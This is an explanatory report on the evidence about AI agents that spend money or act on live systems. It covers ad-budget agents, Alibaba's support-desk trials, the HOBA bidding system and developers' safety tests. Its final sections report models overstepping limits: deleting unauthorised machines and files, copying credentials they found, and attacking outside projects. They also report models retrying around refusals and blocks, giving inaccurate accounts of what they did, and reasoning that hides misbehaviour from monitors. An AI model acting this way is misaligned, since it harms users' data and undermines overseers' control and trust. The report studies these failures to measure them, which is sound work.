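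The simplest explanation for the lack of cases is that few agents control much ad money. In August, MediaPost's *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (2026) reported that marketers are happy to let AI analyse results and draft ads but are much less comfortable letting it control budgets or bids without supervision. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, discusses a November panel at which Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media, part of one of the largest advertising groups, said that no task should be fully autonomous. The agents Harden described watch live campaigns, flag anomalies and suggest reasons for them. They can't spend the client's money, though they can waste an analyst's time.

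Some tests go further. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* reports that since June, the agency Rise has been testing agents that buy ads for an unnamed supermarket client. The Meta connectors described earlier also let any advertiser's agent change live budgets. So agents that could overspend are almost certainly in use, and some have probably overspent without anyone reporting it.

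### Mistakes that builders describe

People who build ad agents write about more ordinary problems. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists confident mistakes, noisy alerts and conversion lag, the delay between an ad and the sale it leads to. None of these requires a malfunction, since an agent can read the account and do the arithmetic correctly and still misallocate the budget.

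Agents' confident mistakes often come from missing information about the business. Rooijmans, in *[PPC + AI] Building PPC Agents*, a practitioner's guide to agents for Google Ads, compares an agent to "an intern with terrifying confidence". The agent has general knowledge of how Google Ads works, but no information about the client's profit margins or which search terms attract people who never buy.

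Suppose a shop sells headphones for $100 with a margin of $10, and phone cases for $60 with a margin of $40. It costs $12 in ads to sell one pair of headphones and $15 to sell one case. An agent given only revenue and ad spend will calculate that headphones bring in more than $8 per dollar of advertising and cases only $4, so it will move the budget to headphones. The shop then loses $2 on every pair it sells, when it could have made $25 on every case. That month's report would show rising revenue and a high return on ad spend.

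Alerts are noisy when they are based on small numbers. A campaign that averages nine sales a day will have six or fewer on about one day in five by chance alone. If the agent sends an alert whenever sales fall by a third or more, a shop with 20 such campaigns will get about four false alerts a day, and its staff will soon stop reading them. An agent with permission to act on its own alerts would be worse, because it would keep moving money in response to random variation.

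Conversion lag, the delay between an ad and the sale it produces, distorts comparisons between campaigns. For example, one campaign might spend $1,000 a day and eventually get 50 sales from each day's ads, but only 20 of them on the same day. A second campaign might also spend $1,000 a day and get 25 sales, all on the same day. The next morning, the first campaign appears to cost $50 per sale and the second $40. An agent that acts on those figures will cut the first campaign's budget, even though its real cost is only $20 per sale. The cut also makes the mistake harder to notice, because a smaller campaign produces fewer late sales.

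These numbers are made up, but any software that compares yesterday's results can easily make the same errors. A competent human buyer knows that people take longer to buy a mattress than socks. An agent's builder has to supply that knowledge, or at least stop the agent from judging a campaign before most of its sales have come in.

Apparently good results can also mislead an agent. Jeff Eisenfeld of the agency Media by Mother told Ad Age that a sudden jump in performance may mean that an ad purchase worked very well or that the measurement system has a fault. Eisenfeld thinks an agent can't tell which without the context that people have. That seems too strong, since a builder could give the agent the same context or have it wait for confirmation. But if a tracking error inflates reported sales, an agent that raises the budget in response could spend a lot before anyone fixes the error.

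### Why the harm is hard to see

Harm is harder to measure when an agent moves an ad budget than when one deletes a database. The company knows what was in the database the day before, but nobody can observe the sales that the old budget would have produced. If sales fall 10% the following week, the cause may be the agent, the weather or a competitor's discount.

The available measurements can overstate or understate the sales that ads produce. As explained earlier, platforms tend to credit their own ads with sales that would have happened anyway. Last-click measurement, which gives all the credit to the last ad a customer clicked, undercounts sales from ads that people watch and remember but don't click. Search Engine Journal reports that it can miss up to 79% of the sales that automated campaigns produce on TikTok. An agent may therefore keep funding useless ads if it relies on the platform's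 numbers, or stop useful ones if it relies on last clicks. Randomised experiments avoid much of this problem, but advertisers have to plan them in advance.

After the 2023 overspending, AdExchanger pointed out that small advertisers, such as a dental practice or a cheese shop, don't check their ad dashboards every week and might not recognise the problem if they did. Meta hadn't notified the affected advertisers directly, so thousands of them may never have learned that they could ask for a refund. The error multiplied prices several times over, and a shop that missed it has little chance of noticing an agent that wastes 8% of the shop's budget every month.

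### The $48,000 example

Even a careful advertiser has to wait for results, and an agent can keep spending in the meantime. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, an opinion column on AdExchanger, Popov describes a hypothetical brand that gives an agent $200,000. The agent starts moving $1,000 an hour into a new mix of streaming-television ads and ads on retailers' sites. The first sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours to arrive, and by then the agent has committed $48,000 to the untested mix.

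The total budget does nothing to limit this. The amount at risk is the hourly spending on the change multiplied by the hours until the results arrive, and the total only matters if the agent runs out of money first. Popov's example is in the first row below, and the other rows change one number at a time:

| Total budget | Hourly spending on the change | Wait for results | Committed before results |
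|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,000 | 48 hours | $48,000 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 48 hours | $48,000 |
| $200,000 | $500 | 48 hours | $24,000 |
| $200,000 | $1,000 | 4 weeks | $200,000 |

Halving the budget makes no difference. In the last row, the budget does stop the spending, but only after all of it has gone into the untested change. A four-week wait isn't unusual for something like a car or a mortgage, since people rarely commit to one within two days of seeing an ad.

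A limit on the overall rate of spending, which advertisers call pacing, helps a little more, but it doesn't distinguish between ads that have worked for years and an idea the agent has just come up with. If the limit is $1,000 an hour, the agent can spend all of it on the new idea.

The brand bought ads with the $48,000, though, so the money isn't a loss, and the new mix may be better than the old one. If it's 20% less effective, the brand has lost the equivalent of $9,600. Popov also notes that the first results won't settle which mix is better, since they give only an estimate with a margin of error. If the agent changes the audience and the bids in the same two days, it will be hard to tell which change caused the result.

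Popov proposes a separate "risk budget", the most an agent may spend on an unproven change before it has to show evidence or get fresh approval. With a limit of $12,000, the agent in the example would have to stop after 12 hours and wait another 36 for the figures. The limit has to cover the whole change, so that the agent can't restart the count by moving the same idea to another channel or handing it to a second agent. Everyone also has to agree beforehand on a measure of success other than the agent's own confidence.

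This would limit losses, but the brand may not learn anything from a small test. If each sale costs $200 in advertising, $12,000 buys about 60 sales, and a 20% drop would be only 12 sales, which could easily be chance. The brand would then have to raise the limit or accept weak evidence. Even so, a person would make that decision, knowing how much money was at stake.

An advertiser can also try to make somebody else pay for bad results. TikTok gives ad credits on certain automated shopping campaigns when the return falls below 90% of the daily target, but TikTok measures the results itself and excludes many situations, including any day the advertiser pauses the campaign. Popov also warns about vendors who take a percentage of ad spend, because they earn less whenever their agent stops to wait for evidence.

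### The $50,000 accounting agent

A real case from September 2026 involved a sum close to Popov's. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes it, drawing on what investigators at Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, and Google's threat researchers saw in the field. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The loop, which involved no attacker, generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way. Although the agent did accounting, the case could easily end up in lists of advertising failures because it involves an agent and a runaway bill.

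This was computing cost, not ad spend. The agent wasn't buying anything for the company except more processing.

In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a retelling by a firm that runs its own agents, Churchill (2026) adds that the company was a global financial-services provider. The agent was reconciling the company's ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and a formatting tool failed. The agent should have stopped and asked a person for help, but it kept trying to correct the record. These details are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because the company isn't named.

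The accounting loop's bill works out at a little over $3 a call, at more than four calls a second. A limit of 1,000 calls an hour would have kept it to about $3,300, and an alert for unusually high call rates would have caught the loop. Neither would help in Popov's example, where the agent might need only one call to change the mix, and the ad platform would then keep spending $1,000 an hour by itself.

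Wasteful spending by an agent can also be easier to catch early in cloud operations than in advertising. On AWS, the log records an agent's call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). A company that sets an alarm on the calls can therefore stop a loop well before the cost appears, and it doesn't need an experiment to tell that 15,000 attempts to repair one record are a waste of money. In advertising, the spending can appear on the dashboard the same day, but evidence that it was a mistake may take weeks to emerge, if it emerges at all.

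Ad agents can run up large computing bills, and agencies have begun to worry about this. Jonathan Whiteside of the agency Dept told Digiday that things "can get out of control very, very quickly" when nobody monitors these tools. A cap on campaign spending of $5,000 a day, for example, doesn't limit the agent's computing costs.

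## Randomised experiments with live customers and campaigns

A randomised experiment can show what happens without the agent and how many tasks there were in total, both of which are missing from the case reports. The company randomly chooses which workers, customers or campaigns get the agent. With enough of them, the two groups are alike in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the agent caused the difference. The company's logs cover every task in both groups, which gives the total.

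### An agent on Taobao's support desk

Taobao is the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its support workers are remote gig workers who answer customers by text, usually about three at a time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report what happened when Alibaba gave some of these workers an agent to supervise. (This is a separate paper from the comparison of incident registries by Wang and colleagues described earlier.)

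Alibaba randomised workers rather than customers, using employee IDs to assign 302 to the treatment group and 345 to the control group. From 1 to 14 August 2024, everyone worked without the agent. From 15 to 31 August, the agent handled certain chats for the treated workers, while the control workers kept answering everything themselves. The analysis subtracts the change in the control workers' results between the two periods from the change in the treated workers' results, which cancels out the effect of a sale or payment fault that affected everybody. The data cover 680,676 chats.

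The agent handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats and were mostly about payments and promotions. It identified the problem from the order and earlier messages, asked follow-up questions, and applied the solution in Alibaba's written procedures without waiting for approval. The paper doesn't list the transactions the agent could carry out, so it's unclear whether it could send money by itself.

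Each of these chats also had a designated worker who could watch it and take over at any time. Two algorithms monitored the chat, one for signs of frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests outside the agent's scope. If either flagged the chat, the system handed it to the worker, who had to finish it.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

The brackets in this table hold 95% intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors:

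| Effect of the agent on | Standard chats | Treated workers' other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −15.5% (−20.6 to −10.0) | −1.8% (−3.1 to −0.4) | −3.1% (−4.5 to −1.8) |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.091 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.055 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
| Customers back within 7 days with the same issue | +2.3 points (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.3 points (−0.5 to +1.1) |

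The paper reports that standard chats became 16.8% shorter, but that figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale treated as a percentage. The exact reduction is 1 − e^−0.168, or 15.5%. The difference is small here but much larger for some results below.

A fall of 0.41 points is substantial when the average rating is 3.57. The effect on repeat contacts, which Alibaba treats as a sign that the problem wasn't solved, is less clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made no material difference to whether customers' problems were solved, which seems too reassuring. The interval includes an increase of five repeat contacts per 100 chats, and when the researchers reran the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. A modest rise in unsolved problems fits the data at least as well as no change. The measure also excludes customers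 who gave up without making contact again.

Meanwhile, the treated workers did slightly better in the chats they still handled from start to finish. They switched away from those chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. Because these chats outnumbered the standard ones by sixteen to one, their small gain outweighed the large loss. The desk's average rating therefore showed no harm, even though the customers who got the agent were clearly less happy.

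Pay may have contributed to the gap between the groups. For most chats, workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus. For the standard chats, they earned a rate per chat regardless of who finished it, apparently with no bonus. Workers therefore had good reason to concentrate on the chats with a bonus and little reason to rescue one that the agent had spoiled. If the control workers had the same pay rule, which the paper doesn't make clear, pay alone can't explain the gap. But a company that paid workers for rescuing chats might get better results.

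The agent dates from May 2024, and today's models are much stronger, so the effects may differ in size for a current system. The comparison lasted 17 days, until Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers on 1 September 2024.

### When a worker took over

Workers finished about two thirds of the agent's chats (7,541 of 11,507). The data include three kinds of escalation. In a technical escalation, the algorithm detected a request that the agent couldn't handle. In an emotional escalation, it detected frustration or doubts about the service. In a human-initiated escalation, the worker stepped in before the algorithm detected either problem.

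The control group had no agent and so no escalations to compare. Instead, the researchers paired each of the agent's chats with a control worker's chat that had started in much the same way, with a similar issue, opening mood, customer and worker record. They found pairs for 11,069 chats:

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 (−1.04 to −0.68) | −0.6 points (−2.4 to +1.2) |
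| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | −0.01 (−0.18 to +0.17) | +0.4 points (−1.4 to +2.2) |
| Human-initiated escalation | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 (−0.89 to −0.16) | −3.2 points (−6.9 to +0.5) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 (−1.27 to −0.58) | +6.0 points (+1.9 to +10.1) |

Technical escalations worked well. They took a fifth longer than purely human chats, but customers rated them about the same. Emotional escalations, the paper's main concern, went badly on every measure.

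However, emotional escalations account for little of the overall drop in ratings at Alibaba. Multiplying the rating change for each type of chat by its share of chats and adding the results gives a fall of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. About two thirds of that 0.45-point fall comes from chats that the agent finished alone, and less than a fifth comes from emotional escalations.

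Wang and colleagues think the low ratings reflect a dislike of the agent's style, because customers who dealt only with the agent didn't come back more often. That may be right, but a sample chat in the paper suggests that some of the low ratings may come from people who got a wrong answer and gave up. A customer had paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. After the customer persisted, a worker took over, found an unrefunded service fee and returned the rest. If the customer had accepted the agent's answer, the chat would have counted as one with no escalation.

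The pairing also has a selection bias that randomisation would have avoided. The emotional escalations are by definition chats that went badly, while their partners were only similar at the start. Some customers lose their temper with anyone, so part of the 0.93-point drop would probably have occurred with a human too. For the chats without escalation, the bias should favour the agent, because it finished only those that went smoothly enough to raise no alarm. Customers still rated these chats much lower than their partners.

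### The customer's mood at the handover

The researchers had a language model score customers' negative sentiment in each round of a chat from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe). They then rescaled every chat to the same length to compare how sentiment changed from start to finish. Emotional escalations came late, after a lot of negative sentiment had built up. Technical and human-initiated escalations came much earlier, when negative sentiment was still moderate.

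Workers contributed 43% of the rounds in chats with an emotional escalation, compared with 65% after a technical one and 60% when they stepped in on their own initiative. Based on these shares and the average number of rounds workers handled, the agent appears to have exchanged about seven rounds with frustrated customers before a worker joined, compared with about three in technical cases.

Workers also sent fewer messages after an emotional escalation than after a technical one (8.9 on average, against 10.0). They proposed less specific solutions and showed less initiative, but were just as empathetic. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. They argue that earlier intervention would keep workers engaged and limit the damage.

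This is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomise the timing. Frustration takes time to develop, so an algorithm triggered by it will nearly always act late and will hand over the most difficult customers. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative may have picked chats that looked fixable. Alibaba could test the idea directly by randomising the sensitivity of the frustration alarm, so that some annoyed customers reach a worker after two failed answers and others after five.

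### An assistant that only suggested replies

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested a more cautious approach. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from 23 January to 19 February that involved 5,940 support workers, all in their first year, and about 2.56 million chats. Alibaba randomly selected 2,895 of the workers to receive an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. The assistant showed the draft only to the worker, who could send it with one click, edit it or ignore it.

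Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08) and shortened chats by 1.1%. It did not measurably change how many customers came back within three days.

The effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only 22% of chats. To estimate the effect of using them, Ni and colleagues in effect divide the gain from access by the increase in use that access caused. For ratings, that is 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or about 0.18 points. This estimate applies to chats in which workers chose to use the assistant.

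Ratings rose in the trial of an assistant that made suggestions and fell in the trial of an agent that acted. These trials can't show that autonomy made the difference, because the systems and the customers' problems also differed. The assistant dealt with returns, refunds and other after-sales issues, while the agent mostly handled payment questions. A clean test would randomly assign the same kind of chat to a worker alone, a worker with suggestions, or a supervised agent.

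Using the assistant's good results as evidence that an agent is ready to act would be a bigger mistake. In the earlier trial, a worker decided whether to send each draft and then stayed in the conversation. An agent has neither safeguard unless a person takes over.

The workers probably helped more by staying in the conversation than by filtering suggestions, since they weren't very good at filtering. The lowest-rated fifth used 40% of the suggestions whose diagnosis matched the issue recorded at the end of the chat, and 37% of those whose diagnosis didn't match. The highest-rated fifth used fewer suggestions but were barely better at picking the ones that matched. Wrong diagnoses therefore often reached customers, but when a customer objected, a person read the objection.

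Even access to the assistant's suggestions lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the highest-rated fifth of workers. Unusually high ratings tend to fall back anyway, so this result depends on a comparison with equally rated control workers, which Ni and colleagues say they made. The best workers who used the assistant spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. In the August trial, workers with the agent switched away from their other chats less, so the effect on workers' attention doesn't carry over from one tool to the other either.

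### A language model that sets limits for a bidding program

In advertising, the closest thing to a live experiment comes from researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *HOBA*, describe a system in which a language model sets the strategy and conventional software places the bids. It works in four steps:

1. Once an hour, the model (GPT-4o) reads a summary of the campaign's spending, results and competition, along with three similar situations from the past. It then writes settings such as the lowest and highest permitted bid and the pace of spending.
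2. Ordinary code forces each setting into a fixed range. The highest bid, for example, can't be more than three times the advertiser's target cost per sale. If the model's output is unusable, the system asks again up to three times and then keeps the previous settings.
3. Every two minutes, a conventional learning program picks one of five to ten bidding programs.
4. That program bids in each auction, and the code again trims the bid to the hourly limits and usually to within 20% of the previous bid.

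If the target is $20 per sale, no bid can exceed $60, whatever the model writes. A program can still win many auctions at permitted prices, so the advertiser also needs a cap on total spending.

From 8 to 14 December 2025, the researchers ran the system on 4,982 live campaigns and compared it with the platform's existing bidding software:

| Measure | Existing system | HOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Value of conversions (sales or other goals) | $18.5 million | $20.0 million (+8.1%) |
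| Conversion value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| Campaigns within their target cost, weighted by spending | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |

Wu and colleagues report all four differences as statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. Dividing conversion value by value per dollar shows that spending was about 4.7% higher under HOBA, so more than half of the 8.1% lift in conversion value came from spending more money rather than spending it better. An advertiser who wanted the whole budget spent would welcome the increase, and so would the platform, because it earns more revenue.

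The test is weak evidence about whether campaigns kept within budget. The last row measures how much of the budget the system used, and the paper doesn't report how many campaigns went over. The same division puts spending under HOBA at about $9.0 million, but the paper reports a combined campaign budget of $8.7 million. Either the figures cover different sets of campaigns or some campaigns overspent.

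It's also unclear how well the comparison isolates HOBA's effect. The paper calls it an A/B test, which usually means random assignment, but doesn't explain how the campaigns were split. If campaigns from both groups bid in the same auctions, some of HOBA's gains may have been the other group's losses. Those gains would shrink once every campaign used HOBA. The platform moved all its ads to HOBA a week later, and the paper reports that the improvement held, but by then no comparison group remained.

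The live test also does not show how much the language model contributed, since the old and new systems differed in several ways. In simulated auctions, removing the model lowered HOBA's score by 7.1%, while removing the program that chooses between bidders lowered it by 10.7%. Replacing the language model with a small conventional neural network lowered the score by only 4.8%.

HOBA is good evidence that a platform can let a language model influence bids without giving it direct control of them. But a general-purpose agent that an advertiser connects to a live ad account won't have HOBA's hourly limits unless someone builds them.

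### Two simulations

Two similar systems have results only from simulations. *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to reason about whether bids should go up or down and a smaller one to calculate the exact adjustment. In simulated auctions, the full version won 382 conversions, compared with 371 for the best conventional method. A version without the final training won 376 but exceeded the advertiser's cost limit by 2% on average. Li and colleagues did not train the models through live bidding, citing safety concerns.

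*DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to divide a fixed budget among several time periods. The aim is for the last dollar spent in each period to earn the same return, because otherwise moving a dollar from a period with a lower return to one with a higher return would raise the total. In simulation, DARA came about 11 to 12% closer to this aim than the strongest rival. One of its two test environments, called a "real-world data environment", is a simulation built from advertisers' past data, and no advertiser's money was at stake.

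DARA's training penalises plans that don't add up to the budget, which makes overspending less likely but not impossible. A company that deployed DARA would need separate code to reject such plans. Neither paper can show how real competitors or customers would respond.

### Cloud operations

The evidence from cloud operations described earlier consists of case reports and vendors' accounts and includes no randomised comparison, though somebody may have run one. A company could do so by randomly sending some alarms to an agent first and the rest straight to an engineer, then comparing how long outages last in the two groups.

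The main difficulty would be the small number of serious outages. Taobao's support desk can handle hundreds of thousands of chats in two weeks, but a company might have 30 serious outages in a year. With 15 in each group, one 12-hour outage would add 48 minutes to its group's average and could easily decide the result. Minor alarms are more common, but an agent that handles them well may still do badly in a serious outage.

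### Why a trial can miss a rare, costly error

Support trials have far more cases, but they can still miss the errors that matter most. In the Taobao trial, the estimated effect on ratings in standard chats had a standard error of 0.114 points. As a rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which is about 0.32 points here.

Suppose that once in every 10,000 chats, the agent sends a $5,000 refund to the wrong person. Even if every affected customer gives one star instead of five, the average rating falls by only 4 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0004 points. That's 800 times too small for the trial to detect reliably. If the agent instead refunds a customer too much, the customer may give five stars and the average could rise.

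The agent handled 11,507 chats in the trial, so at this rate it would make 1.15 such errors on average, with a 32% chance of making none. Only 17% of customers left a rating, so there would be an 82% chance that no affected customer rated the chat. But Taobao handles up to a million chats on its busiest days. If the agent took 5.8% of them, the same error rate would produce about six wrong refunds a day, at a total cost of nearly $30,000.

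Checking every chat would help, but it would not rule out rare errors. If Alibaba had checked all 11,507 chats and found no wrong refunds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,800 (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of chats). That would mean up to 15 wrong refunds on a peak day.

Comparing two rare error rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one error in 10,000 chats to two in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 chats in each group, about 20 times as many as the agent handled. Alibaba's earlier trial was big enough, with about 544,000 chats among the workers who had the assistant. But neither trial reported wrong refunds or financial losses as an outcome, and a larger sample doesn't help with errors that nobody records. A company could greatly reduce the work of finding such errors by checking every refund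 above, say, $500 in both groups, because these would include the costliest payment errors.

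## Laboratory tests of rule-following and destructive actions

Researchers can use laboratory tests to study rare errors without waiting for them to happen in live use, but the results are useful to a company only if the agent fails in the test as it would in live use. OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol gave warning of the kind of damage that users reported after the release. Some public tests couldn't have given that warning because they include only cases with an attacker.

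### A simulated support desk

The tau-bench family of tests, which the software company Sierra started in 2024, simulates customer support. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent gets a written company policy and tools that read and change a database of invented orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

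Delta's mistaken cancellation would make a good task. In the script, the customer would ask to cancel the outbound flight and keep the flight home. The policy would allow only whole-trip cancellations, and the agent could either cancel the booking or transfer the customer to a person. The correct final state would be an unchanged booking. An agent that cancelled both flights and reported that the second was still booked would fail, because the program checks only the database.

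The same database check would miss the Air Canada chatbot's mistake, because a false promise about a refund changes no record. To catch it, the test would have to examine the agent's messages too. Tau-bench checks messages for some facts that the customer needs to hear, but nobody can list every possible false statement in advance. A database check also can't catch an agent that shows one customer another's details, because reading a record doesn't change it.

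### Measuring consistency with pass^k

A support agent gets the same request from many customers and should handle it correctly each time. Pass^k measures this consistency as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Testers estimate it by running each task n times, counting the successes c, and averaging C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k) over all tasks. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials, and C(c,k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes.

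Suppose an agent tries three tasks eight times each. There are C(8,4) = 70 ways to choose four of a task's eight trials. The agent succeeded in six trials of the exchange task in the table below, so C(6,4) = 15 of the 70 choices contain only successes. Its pass^4 for that task is therefore 15 ÷ 70, or 21%.

| Request | Successes in 8 trials | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a broken kettle | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
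| Exchange shoes for another size | 6 | 75% | 21% | 100% |
| Cancel one flight of two | 4 | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Average | | 75% | 41% | 99.5% |

This agent succeeds in three quarters of its attempts, but if four customers made the same request, it would get all four right only 41% of the time on average. The last column shows pass@k, a measure common in coding tests, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate four solutions and keep one that works, but not a shop issuing refunds, because every attempt can pay out money.

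Pass^k is still a poor measure of rare errors, because k can't be larger than the number of trials. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would probably have a perfect record after eight trials, but only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 requests without a mistake. Pass^k also counts all failures equally, so transferring a customer to a person unnecessarily lowers the score as much as sending a refund to a stranger.

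### Simulated outages

ITBench, which IBM released in 2025, applies a similar idea to cloud operations. The testers run an application on a test cluster, introduce a fault such as a wrong setting, and give the agent the resulting alerts, logs and measurements. In a diagnosis task, the grader compares the cause the agent names with the fault the testers introduced. In a repair task, the agent changes the system and the grader checks whether the alerts stop.

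An agent can pass that last check with a harmful repair. An agent that deleted the environment and built a new one, as Kiro reportedly did, might clear every alert, and so might one that restored a three-month-old database. To catch either, the grader would also have to compare the customers' data before and after the repair.

A test suite made up only of real faults also doesn't test whether an agent can leave a working system alone. If an outside payment company causes the alarm, the agent should keep a recent software release in place. Rolling it back is a failure even if the alarm stops an hour later.

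### GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test in which testers insert a user's changes and data into a model's workspace while it works on a task. The model should finish the task without overwriting either.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
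| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs, and in another 39% it left the user's data alone but failed the task. The combined score is more useful than the avoidance score, because a model that did nothing would avoid all damage and score perfectly on avoidance. For earlier models, OpenAI had relied on extra instructions in the prompt to be cautious. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to be careful without them, and Sol scored slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on avoidance.

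OpenAI placed the data where a model was likely to overwrite it, so 17% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. To estimate that rate, the company used a method it calls deployment simulation. It took past coding conversations between its staff and a model and had the new model rewrite the final turn, using only the conversation up to that point. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitoring model graded the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

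In the simulation, Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol for real work. This is good evidence that the simulation can predict changes between models, at least within the company that built it.

One case from that real use resembles the PocketOS deletion. A user had authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running programs and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. In another case, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to a second machine to keep a job running. The PocketOS agent had likewise used a token it found on its own.

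When OpenAI released Sol, it recommended that users supervise the model's longer coding tasks. Complaints about deleted data followed. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of Sol's output, according to which the model had run destructive tests that cleared database tables. The investor Matt Shumer, who had given the agent full access to his Mac, said that it had deleted almost all the files there and posted a screenshot of the deletion command. A few posts can't show how often this happened, but the failures are the type OpenAI had described.

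### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a broader test, set in simulated email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The instructions are ambiguous and some records are easy to confuse, but each task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which tells them when to pause for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

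| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths, so written instructions are clearly worth having. But with the policy, Sol still made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 14 cases, and even Astra did so in about one in 23. For a company that wants an agent to issue refunds, the row for unauthorised transactions matters more than the one for destructive actions.

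Astra could still take destructive actions in the categories where it scored zero. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, but if the 0.3% for service disruption represents a single failure, that category had roughly 300 runs. Zero failures in 300 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. Sol's results depended heavily on the test. It overwrote data in 17% of runs in one test and took a destructive action in 2.9% or none in the other.

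OpenAI also repeated the deployment simulation, this time with 54,218 past tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, or about one per 740. These are among the few published figures that include a denominator. But they come from software engineers' work at one company and cover only the final turn of each conversation.

The drop is too large to be chance, but it may overstate Astra's improvement. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Flags for deletions are probably the least affected, because a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action from the commands alone. The only flags that became more common with Astra were those for searching for credentials, which is a concern for any company with old tokens in its files.

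Two further tests began just after something had blocked the agent. In one, a second model had refused to allow an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying with a similar command, and Astra did so in none. In the other, the software had returned a warning, such as "access denied". Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally surround the models.

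The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute found Astra more likely to make such attacks than Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, although Astra had done better than Sol on OpenAI's own tests. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

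### A cancelled release and a newer model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests, according to Mint, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a conflict between making a model persistent enough to finish hard tasks and keeping it within its authority. OpenAI had also blamed persistence for part of Sol's overreach.

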